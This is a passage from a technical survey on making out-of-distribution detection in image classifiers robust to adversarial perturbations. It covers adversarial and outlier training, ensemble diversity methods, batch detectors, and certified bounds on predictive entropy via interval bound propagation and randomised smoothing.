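| Xu2023Exploring | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 |
| Addepalli2022Efficient | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 |

Robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how robust the entropy is. The Xu network has higher robust accuracy than the Addepalli network, but an attacker can move its entropy almost three times as far. The Addepalli network's entropy moves less partly because its predictions are uncertain even on unaltered images, where its average confidence is about 39 percentage points below its accuracy.

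High entropy on unaltered images is a common side effect. For the four CIFAR-10 networks with the highest robust accuracy, the entropy of these images mostly lay between 0.6 and 1.8 nats. The 0.5-nat threshold used in earlier examples would reject nearly all of the images.

One network had an even smaller span, 0.15 nats, but Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable. The network computes its features by solving a differential equation. This design is known to give attackers misleading gradients, so PGD may have failed to find the harmful perturbations.

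To test unfamiliar images, they mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes and perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images. At 8/255, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five of the six networks, and from 0.840 to 0.348 for the sixth, the Xu network. The five networks did far better than the undefended ResNet-18 tested by Stoica and colleagues, which scored 0.035 with generalised entropy at the same budget, although that test used other unfamiliar datasets. The caption of the results names the entropy-raising attack, but the text describes an entropy-lowering one, which fits the falling scores.

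The same five networks detected unaltered MNIST digits surprisingly poorly, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.78. Handwritten digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs and should be easy to detect, so some of the robustness seems to come with worse performance on easy cases.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) had an accuracy of 95.3%, while the three adversarially trained ResNet-18s in Ledda and colleagues' comparison reached 80.2% to 85.7%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.2% with ordinary training and 55.6% to 64.0% with adversarial training. The best large CIFAR-10 networks lose much less accuracy, as the table shows.

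In theory, an ensemble keeps the protection its members have on familiar images, because if every member gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.90 for every perturbation within the attack budget, their average does too. The closest experiment is still Zeng and colleagues' test of adversarially trained ensembles, which used a short attack.

Ledda and colleagues know of only one earlier study, by Obadinma and colleagues, that proposed defences designed for attacks on uncertainty. One defence trains the model on images perturbed to make its predictions as miscalibrated as possible, and the other rescales the model's confidence scores after training. Both defences are meant to improve calibration rather than protect the predictive entropy of an ensemble.

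### Training on perturbed outliers

If the weakness of ordinary adversarial training is that it never uses unfamiliar images, the obvious remedy is to add some. Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a second, auxiliary set of images that show none of its classes, and penalises any prediction on them that differs from the uniform distribution. An attacker can still look for a confident prediction close to one of these outliers. The robust version therefore applies the penalty at the worst point around each of them:

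min_θ { E_in[ max_δ −ln p_y(x + δ) ] + λ E_out[ max_δ −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x′ + δ) ] }

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on familiar images x. In the second term, PGD searches within the budget around an outlier x′ for the point where the prediction is furthest from uniform. Training then moves that prediction towards uniform. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose that, with ten classes, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is at most 2.40 nats everywhere near an outlier (the minimum possible is 2.30). Then no class can have a probability above 0.28 there, and the entropy is at least 1.27 nats. The same entropy bound holds for an ensemble whose members all meet this condition, because an ensemble's predictive entropy is never lower than the average entropy of its members. But PGD may miss the point where the cross-entropy is highest, and the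 bound covers only the area around that outlier.

ALOE and RATIO both use this objective, ALOE with an L∞ budget and RATIO with an L2 budget. Two earlier methods, ACET and ATOM, perturbed outliers during training but not familiar images. ATOM perturbed only some of the outliers and added an extra output class for unfamiliar images. *HALO* points out that an attacker could still make ACET or ATOM reject familiar images.

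The early results did not survive stronger tests. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked the detection score of each defence directly, using PGD with budgets of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, almost all the defences did worse than random guessing. They found three faults in the earlier tests:

- Some, including those of a method called OSAD, attacked the classifier's label and then checked whether the detector noticed.
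- Some used very small budgets, such as 1/255 for ALOE on CIFAR-10.
- Some never perturbed the familiar images.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also argue that training on outliers works only if the outliers resemble the unfamiliar images the system will later receive, and that they usually don't. Their method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), is meant to cover a wider range of unfamiliar images. It trains a separate network, the discriminator, to tell familiar from unfamiliar features extracted by a single adversarially trained classifier. A third network generates artificial unfamiliar features to fool the discriminator. The training perturbs the familiar images and the real outliers, but not the generated features, because attacking those made training unstable.

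ATD clearly outperformed the earlier defences under the same attacks, but its score comes from the discriminator, so the result is not direct evidence about entropy. In a two-dimensional example in the paper, the region that the discriminator accepted grew when only the familiar points were perturbed during training and shrank when only the outliers were. Protecting against false alarms therefore conflicts with protecting against disguised outliers, a problem that any threshold rule would share.

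*HALO*, published in 2025, builds on a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which separates accuracy on clean images from stability under attack:

−ln p_y(x) + β max_δ KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and here β sets the weight given to stability. *HALO* extends this idea to attacks on both familiar images and outliers. It also adds a "helper" loss, which doubles the perturbation and trains the network to give x + 2δ the label that an ordinary network gives x + δ. This keeps the network from becoming insensitive to changes well beyond the budget, which would reduce accuracy.

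*HALO* also uses a single network. Averaged over the OpenOOD datasets, its AUROC was higher than the next best method's by 0.03 without an attack, 0.09 when the attacker perturbed only familiar images, 0.07 when the attacker perturbed only unfamiliar images, and 0.05 when the attacker perturbed both.

Other recent work changes where the outliers come from. *RODEO* uses a text-guided image generator to create outliers that resemble the familiar images. AROS needs no outlier images, because it samples artificial features from sparsely populated regions around those of familiar images. It then processes them with a differential-equation network designed to make small disturbances die away. Ledda and colleagues warned about misleading gradients in a network of the same type, so AROS also needs testing with gradient-free attacks.

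### Training the members to disagree

The defences so far would work with a single network. With an ensemble, defenders can also train the members together so that a perturbation affects them differently.

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, added a penalty for agreement on noisy images. Their loss for M members is

J = −(1/M) Σ_m ln p_{m,y}(x) + λ · mean over pairs (m, n) of Σ_k p_{m,k}(x̃) p_{n,k}(x̃)

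where x̃ is the training image x with random noise added. The first term rewards every member for classifying the clean image correctly. The second measures how far two members agree on the noisy one. It is 1 if both are certain of the same class and 0 if they are certain of different classes. For members A and B in the earlier example, this agreement is 0.24 before the attack and 0.88 afterwards.

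The detector used the members' rankings of the classes instead of entropy. Each of the five members gave 0 to its most probable class, 1 to the next and so on. The system added up these ranks for each class and rejected the image if the lowest total exceeded a threshold, which was 5 on CIFAR-10. If four members ranked "cat" first and the fifth ranked it third, the total for "cat" was 2 and the system accepted the image. This rule ignores how certain the members are. If all five give "cat" a probability of 0.4 and "dog" 0.35, the total for "cat" is 0 and the system accepts the image, although the entropy is high.

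On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 68.1% of images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which here maximised the summed logits of a chosen wrong class. The ensemble correctly classified only 6.3% of the images the detector accepted, so about 30% of the attacked images were both accepted and misclassified.

Bagnall and colleagues then repeated FGSM in small steps, within an L∞ budget of 0.03, to make the ensemble members agree as well as to produce a wrong label. The last column is calculated from the detection rate and the accuracy on accepted images.

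| Weight on agreement | Flagged | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong label only) | 48.8% | 50% |
| 0.27 | 27.1% | 49% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 37% |

The adaptive attack sharply cut the detection rate but did not cause more undetected mistakes, because more of the images kept their correct label. An attacker using an image from outside the trained classes would not face this trade-off, because the image has no correct label among those classes and only needs to be accepted. The last attack got 92.1% of its images accepted.

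The ensemble also raised false alarms easily. It rejected 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 39.2% of those with random noise of at most 0.02, or about five brightness steps. An attacker could therefore flood a reviewer with rejected images by adding random noise, with little need for gradients. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 81.6%, but the paper gives no figure for the same ensemble without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown.

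Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, made the members disagree in a more targeted way. They trained five networks with dropout together and used the mutual information I as the score, citing the results of Smith and Gal that Feng and colleagues later corrected. For each training image, a single gradient step of size ε lowers the mutual information:

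x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ I)

The loss adds to the usual cross-entropy on clean images the term

5 [ (I(x′) − I(x)) / ln K − ε / 0.02 ]²

with ε drawn at random between 0 and 0.02. The further the attack moves an image, the more the members should disagree about it. With ten classes and an ε of 0.01, the target is a rise of 1.15 nats.

To reflect practical use, Everett and colleagues measured the area under only the part of the ROC curve with at most 1% false alarms, rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test applied the same single-step attack only to unfamiliar images.

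| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary dropout ensemble | Uncertainty training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 0.62 → 0.50 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.75 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 0.84 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 → 0.51 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, Adaptiope | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.53 |

The second row shows that the test was too weak. The attack improved detection on SVHN from 0.68 to 0.84, but an attacker could have left the images unchanged, so the trained ensemble's true robustness on SVHN is at most 0.68. Adaptiope, a set of object images, was almost undetectable with either kind of training.

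A baseline labelled as a deep ensemble scored 0.50 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with and without the attack. Its members had also trained on label-changing perturbations, so it was not a plain deep ensemble.

Uncertainty training lowered accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on the ImageNet subset, and at most 2% on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, it took 2.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.25.

A bigger concern is that this training rewards the ensemble for becoming very uncertain when a familiar image changes by a few brightness steps. Entropy is never lower than mutual information, so if the training succeeded, a rise of 1.15 nats in mutual information would push the image's entropy well over a threshold of 0.5. That is the goal of an entropy-raising attack, which Everett and colleagues did not test.

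Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a method from 2019, trains the members on clean images to differ in how they divide probability among the wrong classes, without encouraging them to disagree about the correct class. It also rewards higher entropy of the averaged prediction. It measures the differences between members by removing the correct class from each member's output, scaling the rest to unit length and computing the squared volume that the resulting vectors span. For two members this is 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity of the vectors, so it is zero if both divide the remaining probability in the same proportions. A perturbation that pushes the members away from the correct class should then push them towards different wrong classes.

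*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later defeated ADP and twelve other published defences, using label-changing attacks adapted to each one. ADP had shaped the members' predictions on clean images, and an attacker who includes all the members in the loss can search for a perturbation that overrides those predictions.

TRS, a 2021 method that also aims for diversity, penalises similarity between the members' gradients, which attackers use. It also makes each member's loss change more smoothly around the training images. The linear model described earlier suggests that this smoothing matters at least as much. In that model, making five members' gradients completely unrelated instead of identical raises the required budget by a factor of at most 2.24, while halving the length of every gradient doubles the budget for any number of members. This reasoning concerns how far an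 attacker can move the logits, so the entropy of a TRS ensemble would still need to be tested separately.

### Detectors that leave the networks unchanged

Changing the score takes less computation than retraining, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on the images the system accepts as long as the classifier stays the same. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 "post-hoc" detectors of this kind on single networks. They perturbed familiar images to change their predicted labels and checked whether each detector flagged them. The attacks included PGD, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The AUROC here is the chance that a detector scores an attacked image as less familiar than a clean one.

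| Score | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ImageNet | DeepFool, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.436 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Generalised entropy | 0.418 | 0.002 | 0.630 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.845 | 0.9995 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.952 | 0.651 |

The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50. Generalised entropy rated almost every PGD-attacked ImageNet image as more familiar than the clean images, because PGD had made the network confident of a wrong class. The Mahalanobis distance detected nearly all of these attacked images but did no better than chance against DeepFool. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it disturbs the features less.

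These attacks targeted the label, not the detector, so a high score shows only that the detector can catch attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse when Fort attacked it directly, as described earlier.

A newer approach judges many images at once. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the features of a single network. Two statistics measure the difference:

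- The first compares how widely the features spread within each set. It takes 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with a Gaussian function of their distance, and squares the difference between the two sets.
- The second adds random noise to each image several times and records how the features vary. It then compares these patterns of variation between the two sets.

*USAD* combines both into one number. It then repeatedly shuffles the images between the batch and the reference set and recalculates the number. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it flags the whole batch. This keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% per batch if clean batches come from the same source as the reference set.

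Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that used PGD to change the predicted labels of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 while keeping the test's statistic low, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The detection rate was 81.8% for batches of ten attacked images, down from 100% under ordinary PGD, and 99.8% for batches of 20. With the first statistic alone, the rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%, so most of the resistance came from combining it with the second.

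Batch testing can reveal a sustained attack but does little to detect a single altered image. In batches of 50 under ordinary PGD, the detection rate was 90% when 60% of the images were clean and only 35% when 80% were clean. The test does not identify which images are altered, and a harmless change, such as a different camera, may also trigger it. The experiments did not cover attacks that raise or lower entropy without changing the label.

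### What does a sound test require?

The tests differ in ways that make their success rates hard to compare.

| Defence or test | Networks | Score | Attack on that score | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Zeng and colleagues | Ensemble | Entropy and top probability | 1 step (captions: 10) | Unfamiliar |
| Adversarial training, Ledda and colleagues | Single | Entropy | 150 steps | Either, not both at once |
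| ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Single classifier | Discriminator output | PGD | Either, and both at once |
| *HALO* | Single | From classifier output | 40 steps | Either, and both at once |
| Agreement penalty, Bagnall and colleagues | Five | Rank voting | Repeated steps, on the training penalty | Familiar |
| Uncertainty training, Everett and colleagues | Five with dropout | Mutual information | 1 step | Unfamiliar |
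| Post-hoc detectors, Lorenz and colleagues | Single | 16 scores | None | Familiar |
| *USAD* | Single | Batch statistic | PGD | Familiar |

None of these tests combines a deep ensemble, its predictive entropy, a long attack and perturbations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Lorenz and colleagues propose a roadmap that starts with strong attacks, then moves to larger models and datasets, then countermeasures, and finally adaptive attacks, though they do not consider this last level the ultimate goal for detectors of unfamiliar images. But adaptive attacks are the relevant test for a system that relies on an entropy threshold and has real adversaries.

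An attack used to test a defence has to optimise the score that the system uses. For a deep ensemble, it must compute gradients through all the members, use a suitable surrogate loss, and judge every final image by its true predictive entropy. It should run until the result stops changing. If detection improves under attack, as in Everett and colleagues' SVHN test, or improves as the attack budget grows, the attack is too weak. If the gradients may be misleading, as with the differential-equation networks, the test also needs black-box attacks or perturbations computed on other networks.

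The operator should set the threshold after the defensive training, using clean familiar images. Reporting the clean accuracy and the share of clean images rejected at that threshold would show how much the defence worsens performance when there is no attack.

Perturbing both groups at once matters because a detector that withstands either attack alone can fail against the two together. Suppose an attacker can raise a familiar image's entropy from 0.3 to 0.8 nats and lower an unfamiliar image's from 1.0 to 0.6. If the attacker changes only one of the images, the familiar image still has the lower entropy (0.8 against 1.0, or 0.3 against 0.6). If both change, the familiar image has an entropy of 0.8 and the unfamiliar one 0.6, so no threshold can accept the familiar image and reject the unfamiliar one.

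## Can a bound on the entropy be guaranteed?

A failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. A certificate is a proof that covers all perturbations within the budget, including those that no attacker has tried. For an unfamiliar image x, an entropy certificate has to prove that

min H(x + δ) > τ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

so that the system always rejects the image. For a familiar image, it has to prove that the maximum of H(x + δ) is at most τ, so that the system always accepts it.

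Computing the exact minimum or maximum entropy is too slow for networks of a useful size. Certification methods therefore compute a bound that is guaranteed to hold but may be loose, while an attack bounds the same quantity from the other side. If PGD lowers an image's entropy to 0.9 nats and a certificate proves that it cannot fall below 0.6, the true minimum lies between those values. A system that rejects images with entropy above 0.5 nats is certain to reject this one, but if the threshold is 0.7, a stronger attack might still get the image accepted.

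An operator can also run the calculation on an incoming image that someone may have altered. If every image within ε of it falls on the same side of the threshold, the unaltered original does too.

### From bounds on probabilities to bounds on entropy

Most certification methods limit how far the class probabilities can move, so the first step is to convert this into a limit on entropy. The total variation distance between two predictions p and q is

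T = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

which is the amount of probability that has to move between classes to turn one into the other. Jabbour and Datta (2023), in *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities*, give the standard inequality:

|H(p) − H(q)| ≤ T ln(K − 1) + h(T)

where h(T) = −T ln T − (1 − T) ln(1 − T) is the binary entropy. It applies for T up to 1 − 1/K. Beyond that, the limit is simply ln K, as *Tight uniform continuity bound for a family of entropies* (2017) shows.

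For ten classes and T = 0.1, the entropy can change by up to 0.22 + 0.33, or about 0.54 nats. This is more than the threshold of 0.5 nats used in earlier examples, so the inequality cannot certify any familiar image at T = 0.1. It can certify an unfamiliar image only if the entropy starts above 1.04 nats. Certifying a familiar image with an entropy of 0.05 nats would require T to stay below 0.08.

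The inequality holds with equality when one prediction is certain and the other has probability T spread evenly over the remaining classes. For uncertain predictions, the bound can be much larger than the greatest possible change in entropy. If all ten classes start at 0.1, moving 0.1 of probability lowers the entropy by at most 0.14 nats, which happens when all of one class's probability moves to another class.

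Jabbour and Datta also discuss sharper bounds for cases where no single class probability changes by more than r. One replaces ln(K − 1) with ln(Kr/T − 1). With r = 0.05 in the same example, the largest possible change in entropy drops from 0.54 to 0.46 nats.

It is often better to skip T and work with the top probability. If no class can exceed a probability c, where c is at least ½, the entropy is at least h(c). A certificate that no class exceeds 0.80 therefore keeps an unfamiliar image at 0.50 nats or above. If the top class of a familiar image always keeps a probability of at least q, where q is at least 1/K, the entropy is at most

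h(q) + (1 − q) ln(K − 1)

To stay below 0.5 nats, q must be just over 0.91 with ten classes and just over 0.94 with a hundred.

### Combining the members' bounds

If member m's probability for class k stays between l_mk and u_mk for every perturbation within the budget, the ensemble's probability for that class stays between the averages of these limits over the members. Likewise, the ensemble's total variation T is at most the average of the members' values. An ensemble of five can therefore be certified by computing bounds for each member separately and averaging them.

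The result may be loose because the members' worst cases can occur at different perturbations. Suppose only two perturbations are possible. The first leaves member A with a probability of 0.9 for the correct class and member B with 0.5, and the second does the reverse. Each member's lower limit is 0.5, so the averaged limit is also 0.5. The ensemble's actual probability is 0.7 in both cases because one member compensates for the other, an intended benefit of ensembles that separate calculations leave out.

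Bounds on the members' entropies are less useful than bounds on their probabilities. An ensemble's entropy is never below the average of its members' entropies, so averaging their guaranteed lower bounds gives a guaranteed lower bound for the ensemble, which is the kind needed for an unfamiliar image. Averaging their upper bounds does not give a guaranteed upper bound, because the ensemble's entropy can be high even when each member is certain, if they favor different classes.

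### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation replaces each input and activation in a network with a lower and an upper limit. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the inputs' upper limits and negative weights by their lower limits. For the lower limit, it does the reverse.

Take an image with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and an L∞ budget of 0.1. The first value can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. A layer with two units computes

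a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and the logit of class 1 exceeds that of class 2 by a + 2b.

| Quantity | Unperturbed | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Logit gap, a + 2b | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

If there are two classes and the top probability is at most 0.75 under every allowed perturbation, the entropy is always at least 0.56 nats. A system that rejects images with entropy above 0.5 nats will therefore reject the image under all of these perturbations.

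The true minimum is 0.60 nats, because the logit gap never exceeds 0.9. Unit a reaches its upper limit only at (0.6, 0.3) and unit b only at (0.4, 0.5), but the method treats both limits as reachable in the same image. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer and can make the final limits useless unless training keeps the errors small.

### Certified low confidence on unfamiliar images

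Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained single networks in this way and called the method GOOD. For each auxiliary outlier, they compute an upper limit on the difference between every pair of logits within an L∞ budget. If b is the largest of these limits, training adds the penalty

ln(b²/2 + 1)

to the usual loss on familiar images. The logarithm is there because b can start out orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. When b reaches zero, the prediction is uniform everywhere within the budget.

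Some outliers closely resemble familiar images, and forcing low confidence around them also lowers confidence on the familiar ones. The variant GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch, while GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all of them.

The guaranteed AUROC below uses the highest confidence that the certificate allows for each unfamiliar image. The familiar images are unperturbed.

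| Method and data | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary training → GOOD | AUROC without attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₁₀₀, MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, MNIST against letters | 0.3 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 95.5% → 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% → 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

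The SVHN result is excellent. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUROC is below 0.5, the value for random guessing, though an ordinary network in the same test fell to 0.130 under attack. GOOD₁₀₀ raised the CIFAR-10 guarantee to 0.542 but lowered the AUROC without an attack to 0.700. The method also needs fairly shallow networks, so "no loss of accuracy" is relative to a baseline of 90.1%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95%.

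Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed this restriction by certifying only a small separate network. Their method, ProoD, has a five-layer discriminator that outputs s, the probability that the image is familiar. An ordinary classifier outputs class probabilities q. The final prediction is

p_k = s q_k + (1 − s)/K

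Interval bound propagation limits s, the weight given to the classifier's prediction, around the outliers used in training. The classifier can have any architecture. Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, none of the K classes can receive a probability above s + (1 − s)/K. The L∞ budget was 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps on a 0–255 scale.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Accuracy, ordinary training → ProoD | AUROC without attack | Guaranteed |
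|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% → 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% → 77.2% | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | Flowers | 96.3% → 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | Aircraft | 96.3% → 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.674 |

Strong attacks came within 1.4 percentage points of every guarantee, so a better certification method would add little for these networks, because the weak part is the discriminator itself. Meinke and colleagues also report that neither ProoD nor any competing method gives a useful guarantee on the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. An operator who uses a fixed threshold needs that guarantee more than one on the AUROC.

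Both methods certify an upper bound on confidence, which implies a lower bound on entropy for each image. For one chimpanzee photograph, GOOD₈₀ guarantees that no CIFAR-10 class gets a probability above 22.7% anywhere within 0.01 of the image. The lowest-entropy prediction allowed gives four classes 22.7% each and a fifth the remaining 9.2%, so the entropy is at least 1.57 nats.

ProoD's formula guarantees a higher minimum entropy than its limit on the top probability would alone, because it spreads the remaining probability, 1 − s, evenly over all classes. With ten classes and s at most 0.5, the top class can reach 0.55, but the other nine keep at least 0.05 each, so the entropy is at least 1.68 nats. A limit of 0.55 on the top probability alone would guarantee only 0.69 nats. The entropy stays at or above 0.50 nats as long as s is at most 0.90.

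The same formula also raises the entropy of familiar images. If s is 0.90 for an ordinary photograph, its entropy is at least 0.50 nats even when the classifier is certain. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant (3 for CIFAR-10) to the discriminator's logit. This multiplies the odds by 20, so an s of 0.5 becomes 0.95, but an s of 0.1 also becomes 0.69. On SVHN, the discriminator alone had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.533 for the combined system.

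The derivation does not require q to come from a single network, so q could be the averaged prediction of a deep ensemble and the lower limit on entropy would still hold. Meinke and colleagues did not test this. The guarantee would cover the ensemble only when it is combined with the discriminator, and it would not protect familiar images, since an attacker could raise their predictive entropy by lowering s.

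### The closest result for a deep ensemble

A literature search up to October 2026 found no published certificate for the predictive entropy of an ordinary deep ensemble. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It certifies the negative log-likelihood (−ln p̄_y for the correct class y) and the Brier score (the squared distance between the prediction and the correct answer) for ensembles of five networks.

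Their method analyses all five members together on the same perturbed image, which avoids some of the looseness of averaging each member's separate worst case. It replaces each ReLU and softmax with simpler bounds, producing a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. The solution is an upper bound on the worst score within the perturbation budget.

The table gives the mean negative log-likelihood over 100 test images, using the best of the softmax limits compared. The budgets are measured in the L∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

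| Dataset | No attack | Limit at 2/256 | Limit at 3/256 | Limit at 4/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.105 | 0.251 | 0.420 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.538 | 2.014 | 2.433 | 2.940 |

A uniform guess over ten classes would score 2.303, so on CIFAR-10 the guarantee at 3/256 is already worse than guessing, though the ensemble was weak to begin with. On MNIST, if an image's score stays below 0.251, the correct class has a probability of at least 0.78, but the image's entropy could still be as high as 1.02 nats. These figures are averages, and many individual digit images may do much better. Each image took about 90 seconds on one processor, although Wei and colleagues had not tuned the software for speed.

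Extending this method to entropy seems feasible. Entropy is concave in the probabilities, so the optimisation can handle its maximum, which matters for familiar images, directly. It can't handle the minimum directly, but Wei and colleagues solve a similar problem with the Brier score by replacing each curve with a straight line between its endpoints. For entropy, such a line lies below −p ln p, so it gives a safe lower limit. It is unknown whether that limit would be tight enough to certify real images.

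An older framework, *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), verifies statements about the output probabilities of networks, including networks with random weights. Its guarantees depend heavily on the quality of the bounds on the intermediate layers. Meinke and colleagues note that GOOD's guarantees are much stronger, because GOOD trains the network to be easy to certify.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks because it only needs their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a method that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A slight perturbation to the image leaves the distribution of noisy copies mostly unchanged, so the vote cannot change much.

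Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the class probabilities of the copies instead of counting votes. If a class has an average probability of P, then after any perturbation with an L2 length of at most R its average stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The worst case is a network that outputs 1 on one side of a straight boundary and 0 on the other.

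Suppose σ is 0.25 and the top class of an unfamiliar image averages 0.30. At R = 0.25, no class can exceed 0.68, so the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least 0.62 nats. It is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 nats up to an R of about 0.34. For a familiar image whose top class averages 0.95, the entropy is guaranteed to stay below 0.5 nats only up to an R of about 0.08. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-sized image, a perturbation of length 0.34 changes each pixel value by 1.6 brightness steps, and one of length 0.08 changes it by a third of a step.

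Kumar and colleagues improve on this by using the whole distribution of the copies' probabilities. If every copy gives the top class exactly 0.55, the simple formula guarantees an average above 0.5 only up to an R of 0.03. The distribution rules out such a sharp boundary, so the guarantee holds for any R. They derive upper and lower limits, but their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test only the lower one, which applies to familiar images. Certifying that the prediction for an unfamiliar image stays uncertain requires the upper limit.

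Most of the computation comes from the number of noisy copies. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives a figure of about 100,000 copies for certifying a label within a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence. An ensemble of five members would therefore need about 500,000 network evaluations per image. Under the simple formula, the ensemble could avoid this fivefold increase by sending each noisy copy to one randomly chosen member, because the expected output is the same.

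The guarantee covers the smoothed ensemble, not the original one, so the operator must also use noisy copies of each image for everyday predictions. The members also need training on noisy images, as *Robust and Accurate* (2022) notes for smoothed classifiers in general. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the repeated evaluations with one evaluation and a formula that approximates the distribution of the outputs. This avoids most of the computation, but any guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

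### Certifying the decision to accept or reject

A detector with a threshold is a classifier with two outputs, so smoothing can certify its decision without bounding the entropy. The detector accepts or rejects each noisy copy of the input, and the majority result becomes the decision. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, certified detectors this way for four single networks that output a distribution over possible class probabilities. They used the entropy of that distribution as the uncertainty score, rather than predictive entropy. One of the networks, DDNet, is trained to imitate an ensemble.

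The table gives the share of images with a certified correct decision at σ = 0.1 and, in brackets, the mean L2 radius of the certificates.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accepted | SVHN rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2% (0.26) | 3.7% (0.10) |
| PostNet | 23.6% (0.17) | 99.3% (0.23) |
| DDNet | 63.7% (0.24) | 27.9% (0.17) |
| EvNet | 53.2% (0.15) | 54.9% (0.11) |

No network did well on both groups, and adversarial training mostly moved the advantage from one group to the other. Many wrong decisions were also certified. For DDNet, 35.1% of decisions were provably stable but wrong even without an attack. The same approach would work for a deep ensemble with an entropy threshold, but it would require evaluating all five members on every noisy copy.

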